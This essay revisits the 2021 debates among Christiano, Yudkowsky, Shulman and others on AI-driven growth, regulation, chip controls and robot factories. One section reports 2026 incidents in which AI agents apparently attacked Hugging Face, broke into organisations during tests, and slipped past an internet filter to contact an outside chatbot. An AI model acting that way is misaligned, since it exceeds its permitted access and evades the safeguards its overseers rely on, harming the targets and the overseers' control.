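| Driving heavy trucks | A bill that California's legislature passed in 2023 | It would have required a human safety driver, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
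| Handling cargo at ports | The 2025 contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts | Keeps a ban on fully automated terminals |
| Selling by telephone | A 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission | Callers need consent before they use an AI voice, as they do for recorded messages |
| Counselling | A 2025 Illinois law | AI can't provide therapy itself; licensed therapists can use it for support |
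| Companionship | A 2025 California law and Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 | Operators have new duties to protect users |
| Lending, insurance and hiring | The European Union's AI Act of 2024 | Many systems will need risk controls and human oversight |

The ports are the clearest example of the late regulation the reader had in mind. Dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a contract that protects their jobs from it. But the contract covers only some American ports, and companies run highly automated terminals in Rotterdam and Qingdao. California's truck bill had a similar aim but never became law.

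Most of the other rules respond to fraud or harm to users, and protecting jobs isn't their main purpose. They still let companies use AI to answer customers who call in, find new customers or write scripts for sales staff. None of the rules in the table stops AI from writing software or controlling warehouse robots, two of the uses Shulman was most confident about.

The Illinois law undermines his suggestion that a licence holder could "mechanically" pass on an AI's advice, because it requires a therapist who uses AI to draft a treatment plan to review and approve it. A therapist in a hurry might approve every plan without much thought, but the state can discourage this by threatening to take away the therapist's licence.

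Yudkowsky expected companion chatbots to flourish because they were hard to regulate, but they were among the first AI products to get laws of their own. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026), the two Chinese companies planned to withdraw some of these products before new rules took effect in July. Such laws also make the economy a little less open to AI than Shulman hoped.

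European lawmakers did the opposite of what the reader feared and postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules as the date for them approached. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. A government can still tighten the rules when AI threatens far more jobs than it does now. So far, though, the restrictions have been narrow, and in most of the sectors on Shulman's list, companies have had more trouble with the technology and with introducing it than with the law.

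### Would governments restrain dangerous AI?

When discussing the pandemic with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that one lesson was that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Such a willingness to restrict technology would make Shulman's economic forecast less likely to come true, but it might improve safety.

Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. The FDA had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests, he said, and the resulting shortage did much more harm than a few inaccurate tests would have done. Governments had also failed to agree on an effective ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose unprecedentedly severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them or even realised they were an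 option. Ngo wanted to show that Yudkowsky was choosing the most pessimistic lesson, not to forecast that governments would handle AI well. The lockdowns support him, although governments imposed them only once people were dying.

Yudkowsky guessed that governments wouldn't react to AGI before a disaster, and would prepare for it about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before anyone defaulted. He thought this more likely than any equally simple alternative, but wasn't sure its probability was above 50%. For a single government, such as the American or British one, he did put it above 50%. He added that two governments somewhere might get as far as a discussion between two cabinet officials.

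The best example of cooperation he could point to was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up to avoid nuclear war. He thought the United States and Russia could no longer set one up if it didn't already exist.

### What it would take

On 25 September, Ngo suggested a way to make the disagreement more precise. He listed past efforts roughly in order of how much "competent power" they had required. The ban on chemical and biological weapons came lowest, followed by the response to Covid, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, the fight against climate change, the Apollo programme and the two world wars. He then guessed how much effort three measures on AI would take:

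- For the US and China to stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI, about as much as the ban on chemical and biological weapons.
- For them to enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy, about as much as the fight against climate change.
- For them to launch a joint AGI project in good faith, about as much as Apollo.

He called these guesses "wild speculations". The joint project seemed less far-fetched to him after he read that President Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission and that Khrushchev had reportedly come close to accepting.

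Shulman and Yudkowsky both thought that keeping other countries out of AI development would be far harder than had been suggested. Yudkowsky thought the effort required would be closer to that of the First World War. Chemical weapons were horrible, he said, and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment needed to produce them. Because AI is profitable, he expected many American allies to refuse to close their chip factories and data centres, especially if the US and China could keep going. He compared the task to banning modern metal-forging so that nobody could build better aeroplanes than those two countries, and thought it would require credible threats of military action against former allies.

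He was also puzzled that Ngo considered a joint project harder than keeping everyone else out. Two countries could agree to a joint project by themselves, but keeping others out means imposing rules on countries that don't want them. He thought coordination gets harder with each country that has to take part and each government or population that dislikes the plan.

Shulman's reason was mainly military. He said states had agreed to give up chemical weapons because they weren't very useful in war, and that some states had used them since. The ban on biological weapons had failed completely, he said, because the Soviet Union agreed to it and then built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and the Americans couldn't be sure it was doing so.

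Shulman was more hopeful about controlling the chips. If dangerous AI needs far more computation than people were using in 2021, it needs the most advanced chips, and only one global supply chain produces those. That chain centres on ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits. One of its most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts. Metal-forging, by contrast, is much cheaper and exists all over the world. Shulman also suggested the US could reduce conflict by sharing the benefits with its allies, or at least letting them place monitors inside its AI programme.

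This argument changed Yudkowsky's mind somewhat. On 4 October he wrote that controlling AI chips might take only as much international cooperation as there was in the First World War, rather than the Second. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology, and that someone would then have to bomb their factories. Shulman replied that China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying to copy it, without success, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of experienced people. He thought that if aliens seized ASML and its suppliers, the world would not be able to replace them within two years but would within ten. Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

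Later events support Shulman on the chips. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and within a year the Netherlands and Japan had added their own controls, without any threat of war. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine but had not yet used it to make working chips. The Chinese government was aiming to do that in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML has been unable to sell China these machines since 2019, so success in 2030 would mean a delay of about eleven years.

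Yudkowsky thought America's allies would accept limits on their own AI industries only under military threat, and the controls don't show otherwise. The prospect of profit has also weakened the controls, as he would have expected. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

Better software would weaken control of chips even if nobody broke the rules. Ngo cited an OpenAI measurement that the computation needed to achieve the same result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. If the computation needed for dangerous AI fell as fast, a system that needed 10,000 chips at first would need about 230 after seven years and five after fourteen. Five chips in an office would be much harder for a government to track than a few enormous data centres. Yudkowsky thought the great powers could control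 AGI during a 44-fold improvement if AGI was otherwise as easy to handle as nuclear weapons. After a deeper change in how AI works, they might have to control individual chips.

### Nuclear weapons and paper treaties

Ngo reminded Yudkowsky in the later chat that pessimism about arms control can be wrong. He said that someone in the 1930s who reasoned as Yudkowsky did might have predicted that people would be building nuclear bombs in their back yards 30 years after the first one, and would have called what really happened "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly accepted this and agreed that things had gone surprisingly well with nuclear weapons.

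Yudkowsky thought AGI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. He argued that not every country can mine uranium, that the centrifuges to enrich it were difficult to build, and that nobody gains by starting a nuclear war. AGI, however, would make its owners richer as it became more powerful, until it passed some unmarked point and killed everyone. Ngo noted that nuclear power makes money too. Yudkowsky answered that a country can get richer by building more nuclear plants, but not by turning up the power of one plant until the atmosphere catches fire.

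Ngo expected that as people learned how AGI worked, they would find more ways to control it, just as knowing how to enrich uranium let them design arms control around enrichment. Limits on computation were already a more obvious option than they had been before modern machine learning. Yudkowsky didn't think complicated things were easier for governments to control just because they had more parts, but he accepted the chip supply chain as a real example.

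Shulman thought verification largely explained why some arms treaties worked and others didn't. The ban on biological weapons had no verification because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. It also allowed "defensive" research, which he considered about as bad as offensive research. Nuclear and chemical agreements did include verification, and he said that it worked. In the AI equivalent of the bioweapons treaty, everyone would sign a nice-sounding, unenforced statement of safety principles and then build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky thought this was extremely plausible.

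Ngo thought governments and society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid, and possibly as much as into climate change. He expected the case for concern to become much stronger once there were striking examples of AI doing things its makers didn't want. But after comparing the effort he expected with the effort his measures would need, he decided he had been too optimistic at the start of the debate.

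### Pauses and accords in 2026

The examples Ngo hoped would persuade people came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that a swarm of the company's AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, another AI company, found that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

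These pauses support Ngo's claim that concrete failures change what people do, although he was talking about governments and wider society. They were also short. OpenAI restarted the large run and six days later, on 3 September, began to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further later that month, stopping other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that the company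 also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

This was probably an expensive decision, but few businesses would want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that customers were happy with. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An enforceable agreement would have to remove this kind of competitive pressure.

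Trump said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, on 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it looks a lot like the unenforced statement Shulman had imagined. An honest outside audit would add something to it by letting others check what the companies were doing. But Shulman was describing a treaty between countries, and the accord doesn't bind anyone outside the six companies, even morally.

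Yudkowsky's prediction looks weaker on diplomacy. He had doubted that modern governments could set up a new hot line, though he was talking about Russia, and had imagined at most a conversation between cabinet officials. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reports that the two countries agreed to regular talks and a channel for dealing with AI incidents after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The agreement sets no limits on AI and provides no verification, so it is far from any of the three measures Ngo had considered. It may still be useful in an emergency, as the original hot line was meant to be.

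The European Union is the clearest exception to his view that governments don't prepare. It passed the AI Act two years before the incidents of 2026. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission, from August 2026, fine companies that make general-purpose AI models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It doesn't let the Commission stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and using it there. To prevent that, the EU would have to rely on the American government or on the company's fear of losing European customers.

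Shulman made no prediction about voluntary pauses, so none of this directly tests his economic forecast. But if companies kept their most powerful models from customers while using them for their own research, AI would keep improving and the rest of the economy would see less of the benefit. Growth would then be closer to the ordinary growth Yudkowsky expected, even without new regulation. OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use as well as release, so it slowed both AI's improvement and its benefit to the economy.

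## Whether automated factories would feed their own growth

An AI product can earn a lot of money without helping anyone make more AI, machines or factories. Yudkowsky cared more about whether AI would help make these things than about the size of the AI industry. In the Shulman and Yudkowsky log, he said that better AI in video games wouldn't "cycle core production loops harder". AI that designs chips does drive such a loop, because the chips can run more AI, and so does a robot that builds robots.

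Suppose an entertainment business earns a constant $100 billion a year from AI, adding that amount to output each year. Another company starts with $100 billion of machines, which each year build new machines worth 30% of their own value, and the new machines do the same. This company produces only $30 billion of machines in the first year, less than the entertainment business adds to output, but after nine years it has more than $1 trillion of machines.

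### The loop through chips

Yudkowsky took the chip loop seriously, as his example of chip production quadrupling shows. Shulman gave some numbers for it in his 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, citing a period when computing power per dollar rose a millionfold while the workforce needed to keep up that progress grew 18-fold. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled about 20 times while the workforce doubled about four times, or nearly five doublings for each doubling of the workforce.

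If AI did this research, every doubling of computing power would also double the number of AI researchers, while the work would get only about 16% harder. Each doubling would take 58% as long as the one before. If the first took twelve months, the second would take seven and the third four. This is some evidence for Christiano's simplified series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the previous one.

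The calculation assumes that chip progress depends only on researchers. Shulman warned that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck, and that the returns were probably lower now that Moore's law was slowing. He also pointed out that a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards, while better software can run immediately on every chip already installed. So he expected software to lead the intelligence explosion, while expanding the hardware would require building factories.

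### Factories as a test

In their chat of 21 September, Christiano and colleagues looked for an event before the very end that would distinguish the two views. Christiano thought of automated factories that build more automated factories within a year, but he expected Yudkowsky to agree that these wouldn't come before a four-year doubling of output. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that factories building factories sounded to him like something long after the end.

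Christiano then suggested they discuss only intellectual work, since Yudkowsky expected physical work to change slowly. But Yudkowsky wanted to keep the example because it could prove him wrong while people were still alive to see it. He chose a demanding version, in which Tesla prepares to build a factory that duplicates everything it depends on, including its mines, chips and solar panels.

Christiano thought Tesla and other companies would try to build factories that build factories. But he didn't expect anyone to automate mining for a long time, because mining is already cheap and refined metal makes up almost none of a factory's cost. He expected chip makers to automate their own plants separately. If he is right, industry as a whole could become able to copy itself without any one company owning a factory that can copy itself, so Yudkowsky's sign might never appear.

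They also discussed a test that doesn't require such extraordinary factories. Yudkowsky asked about the possibility that chip plants would become more automated but their products would hardly get cheaper. Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if costs fell by only half as much as the saved labour implied, and more surprised if they didn't fall at all. Suppose wages are 30% of a factory's costs, and robots replace half of the workers at a third of what those workers cost. The factory's costs should fall by 10%. A fall of only 5% would be slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Anyone with access to the accounts could check this years before an explosion.

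Yudkowsky mostly expected that the world wouldn't let AI weld things. Christiano replied that machines already did virtually all welding. His claim is roughly true of car bodies but not of pipelines or buildings. Still, the car industry shows that a society can hand a skilled manual job to machines on a large scale.

Shah noted the next morning that Christiano expected factories that generate factories before the end and Yudkowsky didn't. Shah attributed this to timing, since people can build less if the end comes sooner. Yudkowsky's own explanation was that AI would still be incomplete and the economy would not adopt most of what it offered. If timing is the main reason, Yudkowsky should expect self-building factories in a world where AGI takes another forty years, but the extra time may not help if the main reason is the economy's resistance.

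### How Shulman thinks robots would multiply

In his interviews of 2023 and 2024, Shulman described what robots would do once AI could match people:

1. AI directs human workers, who supply the hands.
2. Companies convert existing factories to make robots.
3. Robots take over the work of making robots, and growth no longer depends on the number of people.

The coaching in the first step makes the second easier, because people who have never worked in a factory could help to convert one.

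Luisa Rodriguez, another 80,000 Hours interviewer, describes a similar scenario from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo starts with car factories because cars and robots have similar components, and imagines superintelligent AI controlling the first robots as they build more. He thinks this could create a robot economy in months.

The car industry is large enough to matter. It makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and at 1.5 tonnes each they weigh as much as 1.9 billion robots of 70 kilograms. But comparing by weight overstates how many robots it could make, because a robot's hands and joints need small, precise motors and gears that car factories don't make in such numbers. Switching products can also be slow, as wartime production showed. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach a bomber an hour until 1944. Kokotajlo's timeline of months would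 require AI to manage the switch to robots several times faster than Ford's engineers managed the switch to bombers, with a less familiar product.

In Shulman's third step, growth depends on how fast the machine economy can copy all its parts. 80,000 Hours summarises his view as the machine economy doubling every few months, and says this may be conservative because some complex organisms replicate in days.

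Biology is good evidence that fast copying is physically possible, but a fruit fly has an advantage over a factory because it eats fruit, and another organism has already collected and refined most of its raw materials. Duckweed is a better comparison because it grows from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and minerals, and it can still double in about two days. But duckweed can't make the motors that a robot factory would need, and these examples are better evidence of what a mature technology might achieve than of what the first robot factories could do.

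Shulman expected rivalry to push countries to take part in this expansion, and the case for this is much stronger if the doubling time is short. Suppose two countries start with equal robot industries, but one begins expanding a year after the other. If robots double every three months, the late country's industry will be one-sixteenth the size of its rival's when it begins. If they double every two years, it will still be about 71% as large.

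### How long a robot takes to pay for another

The simplest estimate of a robot's doubling time compares what it costs with what it produces. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and each year does work worth $100,000 after paying for its power, repairs and eventual replacement. If its owner continuously spends that money on more robots, the number grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. The doubling time is

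ln 2 × cost ÷ net yearly output

or about 0.69 years. Halving the cost or doubling the output cuts this to about four months. Halving the output raises it to 1.4 years.

The result also depends on how much of the output goes into new robots. If the owner spends only a fifth of it on robots, the doubling time rises from 0.69 years to almost 3.5 years. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point about production loops. Robots that mostly make toasters or clean hotels may be very profitable, but their number grows slowly.

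The formula assumes that a new robot starts work as soon as someone pays for it. In a fast expansion, though, the owner also has to build factories. If it takes *L* years to turn money into working robots, the robots arriving today were bought with the output of the smaller population that existed *L* years ago. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*), where *r* is net yearly output divided by cost. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

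| Time from payment to working robot | Net output is half of cost | Net output equals cost | Net output is twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| One year | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Two years | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Making robots four times as productive cuts the doubling time to a quarter if construction is instant, but only to about half if construction takes two years. Doubling every few months therefore requires very fast construction as well as cheap, capable robots.

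A robot's earnings may fall as robots become common, because human labour would no longer be scarce. But the price of a robot would probably fall too, since much of that price now pays for people's work. Whether automated factories would feed their own growth ultimately depends on how much new machinery a given stock of machines can make in a year, regardless of what people would pay for it.

### The industrial explosion

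The most detailed of these estimates is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and have limited confidence in its methods. They divide the explosion into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

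They estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots replace them. They reason that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. AI might bring everyone close to the best. The number of manual workers might also double if office workers who had lost their jobs took up manual work. Multiplying these factors (2 × 3 × 2) gives twelve, which they round to ten.

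This estimate is probably too high for a gain from advice and management alone. The best firms often have better machines, which an AI manager can't supply. The best workers may also be concentrated in the best firms, so multiplying the two advantages may count some of the gain twice. If better organisation raised output by 50% instead of tripling it, the total gain would be sixfold. Even that would be enormous, and would need far more materials and equipment than factories have now.

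In the autonomous robot factory stage, a network of factories and machines copies itself, although no individual robot does. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because they have to work with equipment built for people, but later machines could have more efficient shapes. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways.

One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. That figure is too short because labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but the researchers expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrive at a doubling time of a year or less.

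There are reasons to expect a longer time. Chip plants, steelworks and refineries already run day and night, so they would gain less from robots that can work around the clock. The value-added figure also excludes the materials and electricity that manufacturers buy. The mines and power stations that supply these have to grow too, and they usually need more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

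The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a rapid expansion would need new factories, and a company that has to recover their cost in a year or two must charge much more per robot than one that can spread it over ten years. That raises the estimate to between one and two years. The researchers then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and office staff whose pay may account for half the cost of a robot.

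Their main text accordingly gives an initial doubling time of around a year, but the appendix with these calculations ends with an estimate of "a few years". Over five years, the number of robots would grow 32-fold if it doubled every year, but only about threefold if it doubled every three years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

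Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. The researchers found no trustworthy data on how fast this would happen, so they looked at other industries. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and each later group of three takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take no more than six years. The total is two years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and ten if it halves after every five. Physical limits must interrupt the process at some point, as in Christiano's series.

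Smaller objects are quicker to build, so the researchers expect machines to keep shrinking until extremely small ones (nanotechnology) can make almost anything. They use animals to guess how fast the number of such machines could double. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so the researchers take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time.

They also check whether growth would reach the Earth's physical limits first. If robots used energy as efficiently as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times as many humanoid robots as companies had made by 2025, which would take about 30 doublings. With costs halving every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours before robots reached that limit.

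Most of the 30 doublings in this calculation come from starting with a product that hardly exists. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman put human energy use at around 10 trillion watts, and 5% of sunlight is only about a thousand times that. If all existing machines grew together, they would reach the limit after ten doublings. At the same rate of learning, the doubling time would fall from a year to about five weeks. More efficient machines would leave room for further growth, but a doubling time of hours requires much stronger assumptions than one of weeks.

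### Why robots would come later

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion. People leave records of their intellectual work in documents and on computers, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Once a company has trained a good AI model, it can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of good robots. AI algorithms also double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years.

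Because of this order, factories would give little early warning. If an intelligence explosion followed human-level AI in less than a year, as Shulman expected in 2021, robots with a one-year doubling time would not double even once in between. As Yudkowsky expected, world output could still be growing at an ordinary rate when AI took over its own research.

Forethought places AI-directed human labour after AI has made human intellectual work useless, but it could start sooner, because the coaching Shulman described in 2021 wouldn't need AI that good. A tenfold gain in output over ten years would mean a doubling every three years, fast enough to satisfy even Christiano. But AI that could coach people so well might also be able to do much of its own research.

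Yudkowsky didn't expect robot factories to matter even after AGI, because he thought AGI would go straight to molecular machinery, which is roughly the last stage Forethought describes.

The main question is how much AI could invent by thinking. If a superintelligent system could design working molecular machines from existing data and have a few laboratories make them, it wouldn't need millions of robots. If it needed years of experiments with instruments that don't yet exist, it would first need a larger industrial base. Forethought says that AI might develop nanotechnology quickly without an industrial explosion, but also that some technologies may not speed up until there is more equipment for experiments.

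### Materials, energy, construction and hands

Materials are cheap at today's scale, as Christiano said, but miners may not be able to increase supply quickly. The International Energy Agency found that large mines opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Most of that time went on exploration and planning, which AI might shorten. Governments can also cut off materials. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said this was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

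Energy supply is unlikely to limit the first billion robots. At 500 watts each, they would use about a seventh of the world's present electricity if they ran all the time, although making them and building their factories would take more. Shulman calculates that in the long run people could harvest enough sunlight to supply a million watts each. That would run either 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain or 10,000 robots as efficient as a human body. He thinks the hardest limit on Earth is waste heat, which would eventually push industry into space.

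Construction is a more immediate problem. Tesla began building its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars that December, so a one-year delay is realistic for a robot factory. Chip plants take longer to build. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, started work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Robot makers could use chips from existing plants at first, but they would have to compete for supply with the operators of AI data centres.

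Shulman answers doubts about a thousandfold increase in construction by arguing that one has already happened. About 10 million early humans had little more than stone axes, while 8 billion people now make an enormous quantity of things. He also argues that a larger population of robots can build more power stations, just as a larger human population can. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the scale absurd, but the earlier increase took many thousands of years, so it doesn't show whether people could repeat it in ten years.

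Shulman takes legal limits on building seriously, and notes that bans on new housing in New York and San Francisco have raised prices to several times the cost of construction. Yet China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and he expects more places to allow construction when the rewards are much higher. Companies can also put robot factories far from any city, which gives them an advantage over housing.

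Dexterity is the main obstacle before AGI. In 2021, Shulman gave the example of Tesla, which had dropped its plans for more fully robotic factories. Musk had admitted in 2018 that the company had automated too much. In the later interviews, Shulman expects advanced AI to quickly solve the problems of controlling robots. That is plausible for software, but even a clever controller can't feel a loose screw through a robot hand without good sensors, and somebody has to design, test and manufacture the hand.

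### Robots at the start of 2026

Robots have been building robots for more than twenty years. The Japanese company Fanuc runs plants where its robots assemble other robots, and some of these plants can operate for weeks without staff. This hasn't caused explosive growth because Fanuc still relies on other firms for many of the parts and materials, and on people to design the robots, maintain the plants and find customers.

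The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles in eight years. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements, such as welding or lifting, and need reprogramming to do a new job.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing faster, from a very low base. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, with Chinese companies making most of them. Annual output would have to double 13 times to reach 100 million, roughly the number of cars and trucks the world makes each year.

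These robots can still do only a narrow range of tasks. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for other robots to weld at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The trial lasted eleven months, but the robots ran for only about 1,250 hours, less than one full-time employee would have worked in that time. Forethought assumes in its calculation that a robot works three times as many hours as a human and produces twice as much per hour.

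In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making two of its car models and use the space in its California factory to build Optimus robots, with a long-term goal of a million a year. This is the kind of conversion Shulman and Kokotajlo describe, though it falls far short of the factory Yudkowsky had in mind, with its own mines and chip plants. Musk said at the time that Optimus was still in development and wasn't yet doing meaningful work in Tesla's factories.

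## Whether AI ability comes by steady scaling or by sudden jumps

Shulman's large gains depend on there being time between useful AI and human-level AI, and a big enough jump in ability would eliminate that time. If AI went from doing a fifth of office work to doing nearly all of it in six months, the systems in between would be out of date before most firms had installed them, and growth would look as ordinary as Yudkowsky expected. A jump from a fifth of office work to half, followed by a plateau, would instead bring Shulman's gains sooner.

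### What animal brains suggest

Large animals can feed large brains more easily, yet dinosaurs and elephants never became as clever as humans. Yudkowsky concluded that apes had inherited better algorithms, which made each added neuron more useful. If AI is similar, finding one missing idea could suddenly make very large networks far more capable.

Shulman answered that most animals gain little from being clever. His guesses imply that an elephant or an orca gets between a tenth and a quarter of the benefit a human gets from intelligence. But an elephant's energy budget is perhaps 12 to 16 times a human's, because energy use rises more slowly than weight, so on these numbers a bigger brain is still slightly more worthwhile for an elephant than for a human. The small benefit therefore explains most of the puzzle, but not all.

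He also thought that primates and birds had evolved better hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons in many species and found that brain mass grows roughly as *n*^1.6 in rodents, where *n* is the number of neurons, but as *n*^1.1 in primates. With ten times the neurons, a rodent brain is therefore about 40 times as heavy, and a primate brain only about 13 times. Signals also travel shorter distances in a densely packed brain, so it can work faster.

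This partly supports Yudkowsky, because compact neurons were an innovation that changed the returns to brain size. But the innovation was in packing, which is closer to a better chip than to a secret algorithm, and primates still had to add many neurons afterwards.

Among humans, brain volume has a correlation of 0.3–0.4 with cognitive ability, so it accounts for only 9–16% of the variation between people. Shulman suggested that harmful mutations, curiosity, the length of childhood and the motivation to think things through might explain some of the rest. He thought all of this fitted what researchers see in machine learning, but he didn't consider it conclusive.

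Cotra found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument that matters more for AI. The dinosaur example shows at most that some innovation came between dinosaurs and primates, and Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require a major one between chimps and humans. So AI may already have had its equivalent, in the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them. The biological evidence doesn't show whether the decisive idea has already been found.

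Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, summed up the gradualist side in a follow-up chat with another explanation for humanity's sudden success. On this view, human brains had merely become good enough for culture to accumulate, and people could build spaceships because of it. If so, the speed of our rise is a poor guide to AI, since language models start out by learning from that accumulated culture.

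### Jumps in technology and in games

The AI Impacts data had made Shulman more confident that large jumps are rare, and he thought even the clearest exception, the atomic bomb, was less abrupt than it looks. It was built by the country with the most to spend on weapons, and the big gains in military power per dollar came over the following decade, with the hydrogen bomb. He saw progress in AI software as uneven but not "drastically jumpy", by which he meant ten years' gains in a single year.

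He had also won a bet with this kind of reasoning. He bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol in large part because he agreed with Christiano that Go programs had been improving at a fairly regular rate and that DeepMind had then spent enormously more than anyone before it. He also considered how well an earlier version had played against the professional Fan Hui, and how DeepMind was likely to decide when it was ready for a match. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning.

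Later progress in Go fits the gradualist view less well. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. His best guess, after allowing for extra hardware and other complications, was that AlphaZero had arrived ten years ahead of schedule.

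Christiano's explanation was that few people had worked on Go. He expected big jumps in neglected fields and steady progress in crowded ones, and expected AI to be very crowded by the time it could transform the world. Yudkowsky thought the research that leads to AGI might be neglected too, until it suddenly worked.

That autumn, a new system called EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky briefly thought he had proof, writing that if the result was true, it would falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. An outside estimate then put the improvement over DeepMind's earlier system at about fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold improvement over two years was standard for software, and conceded a point to Christiano.

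Yudkowsky also cited Steve Jobs, who he had heard couldn't find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, although by gradualist reasoning there must be such a person among billions. He expected leading AI projects to lack close rivals in the same way. Shulman replied that statistics already lead us to expect this about Jobs, because hardly anyone is exceptional in several respects at once. He said the same kind of data suggest that leaders in new technology are usually months to a few years ahead.

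### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is 2.3 when *p* is 10% and 1.6 when it is 20%. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a model's average loss *L* falls with the computation *C* used to train it, roughly as

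*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

if the model's size and data grow suitably. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The returns are low but very regular.

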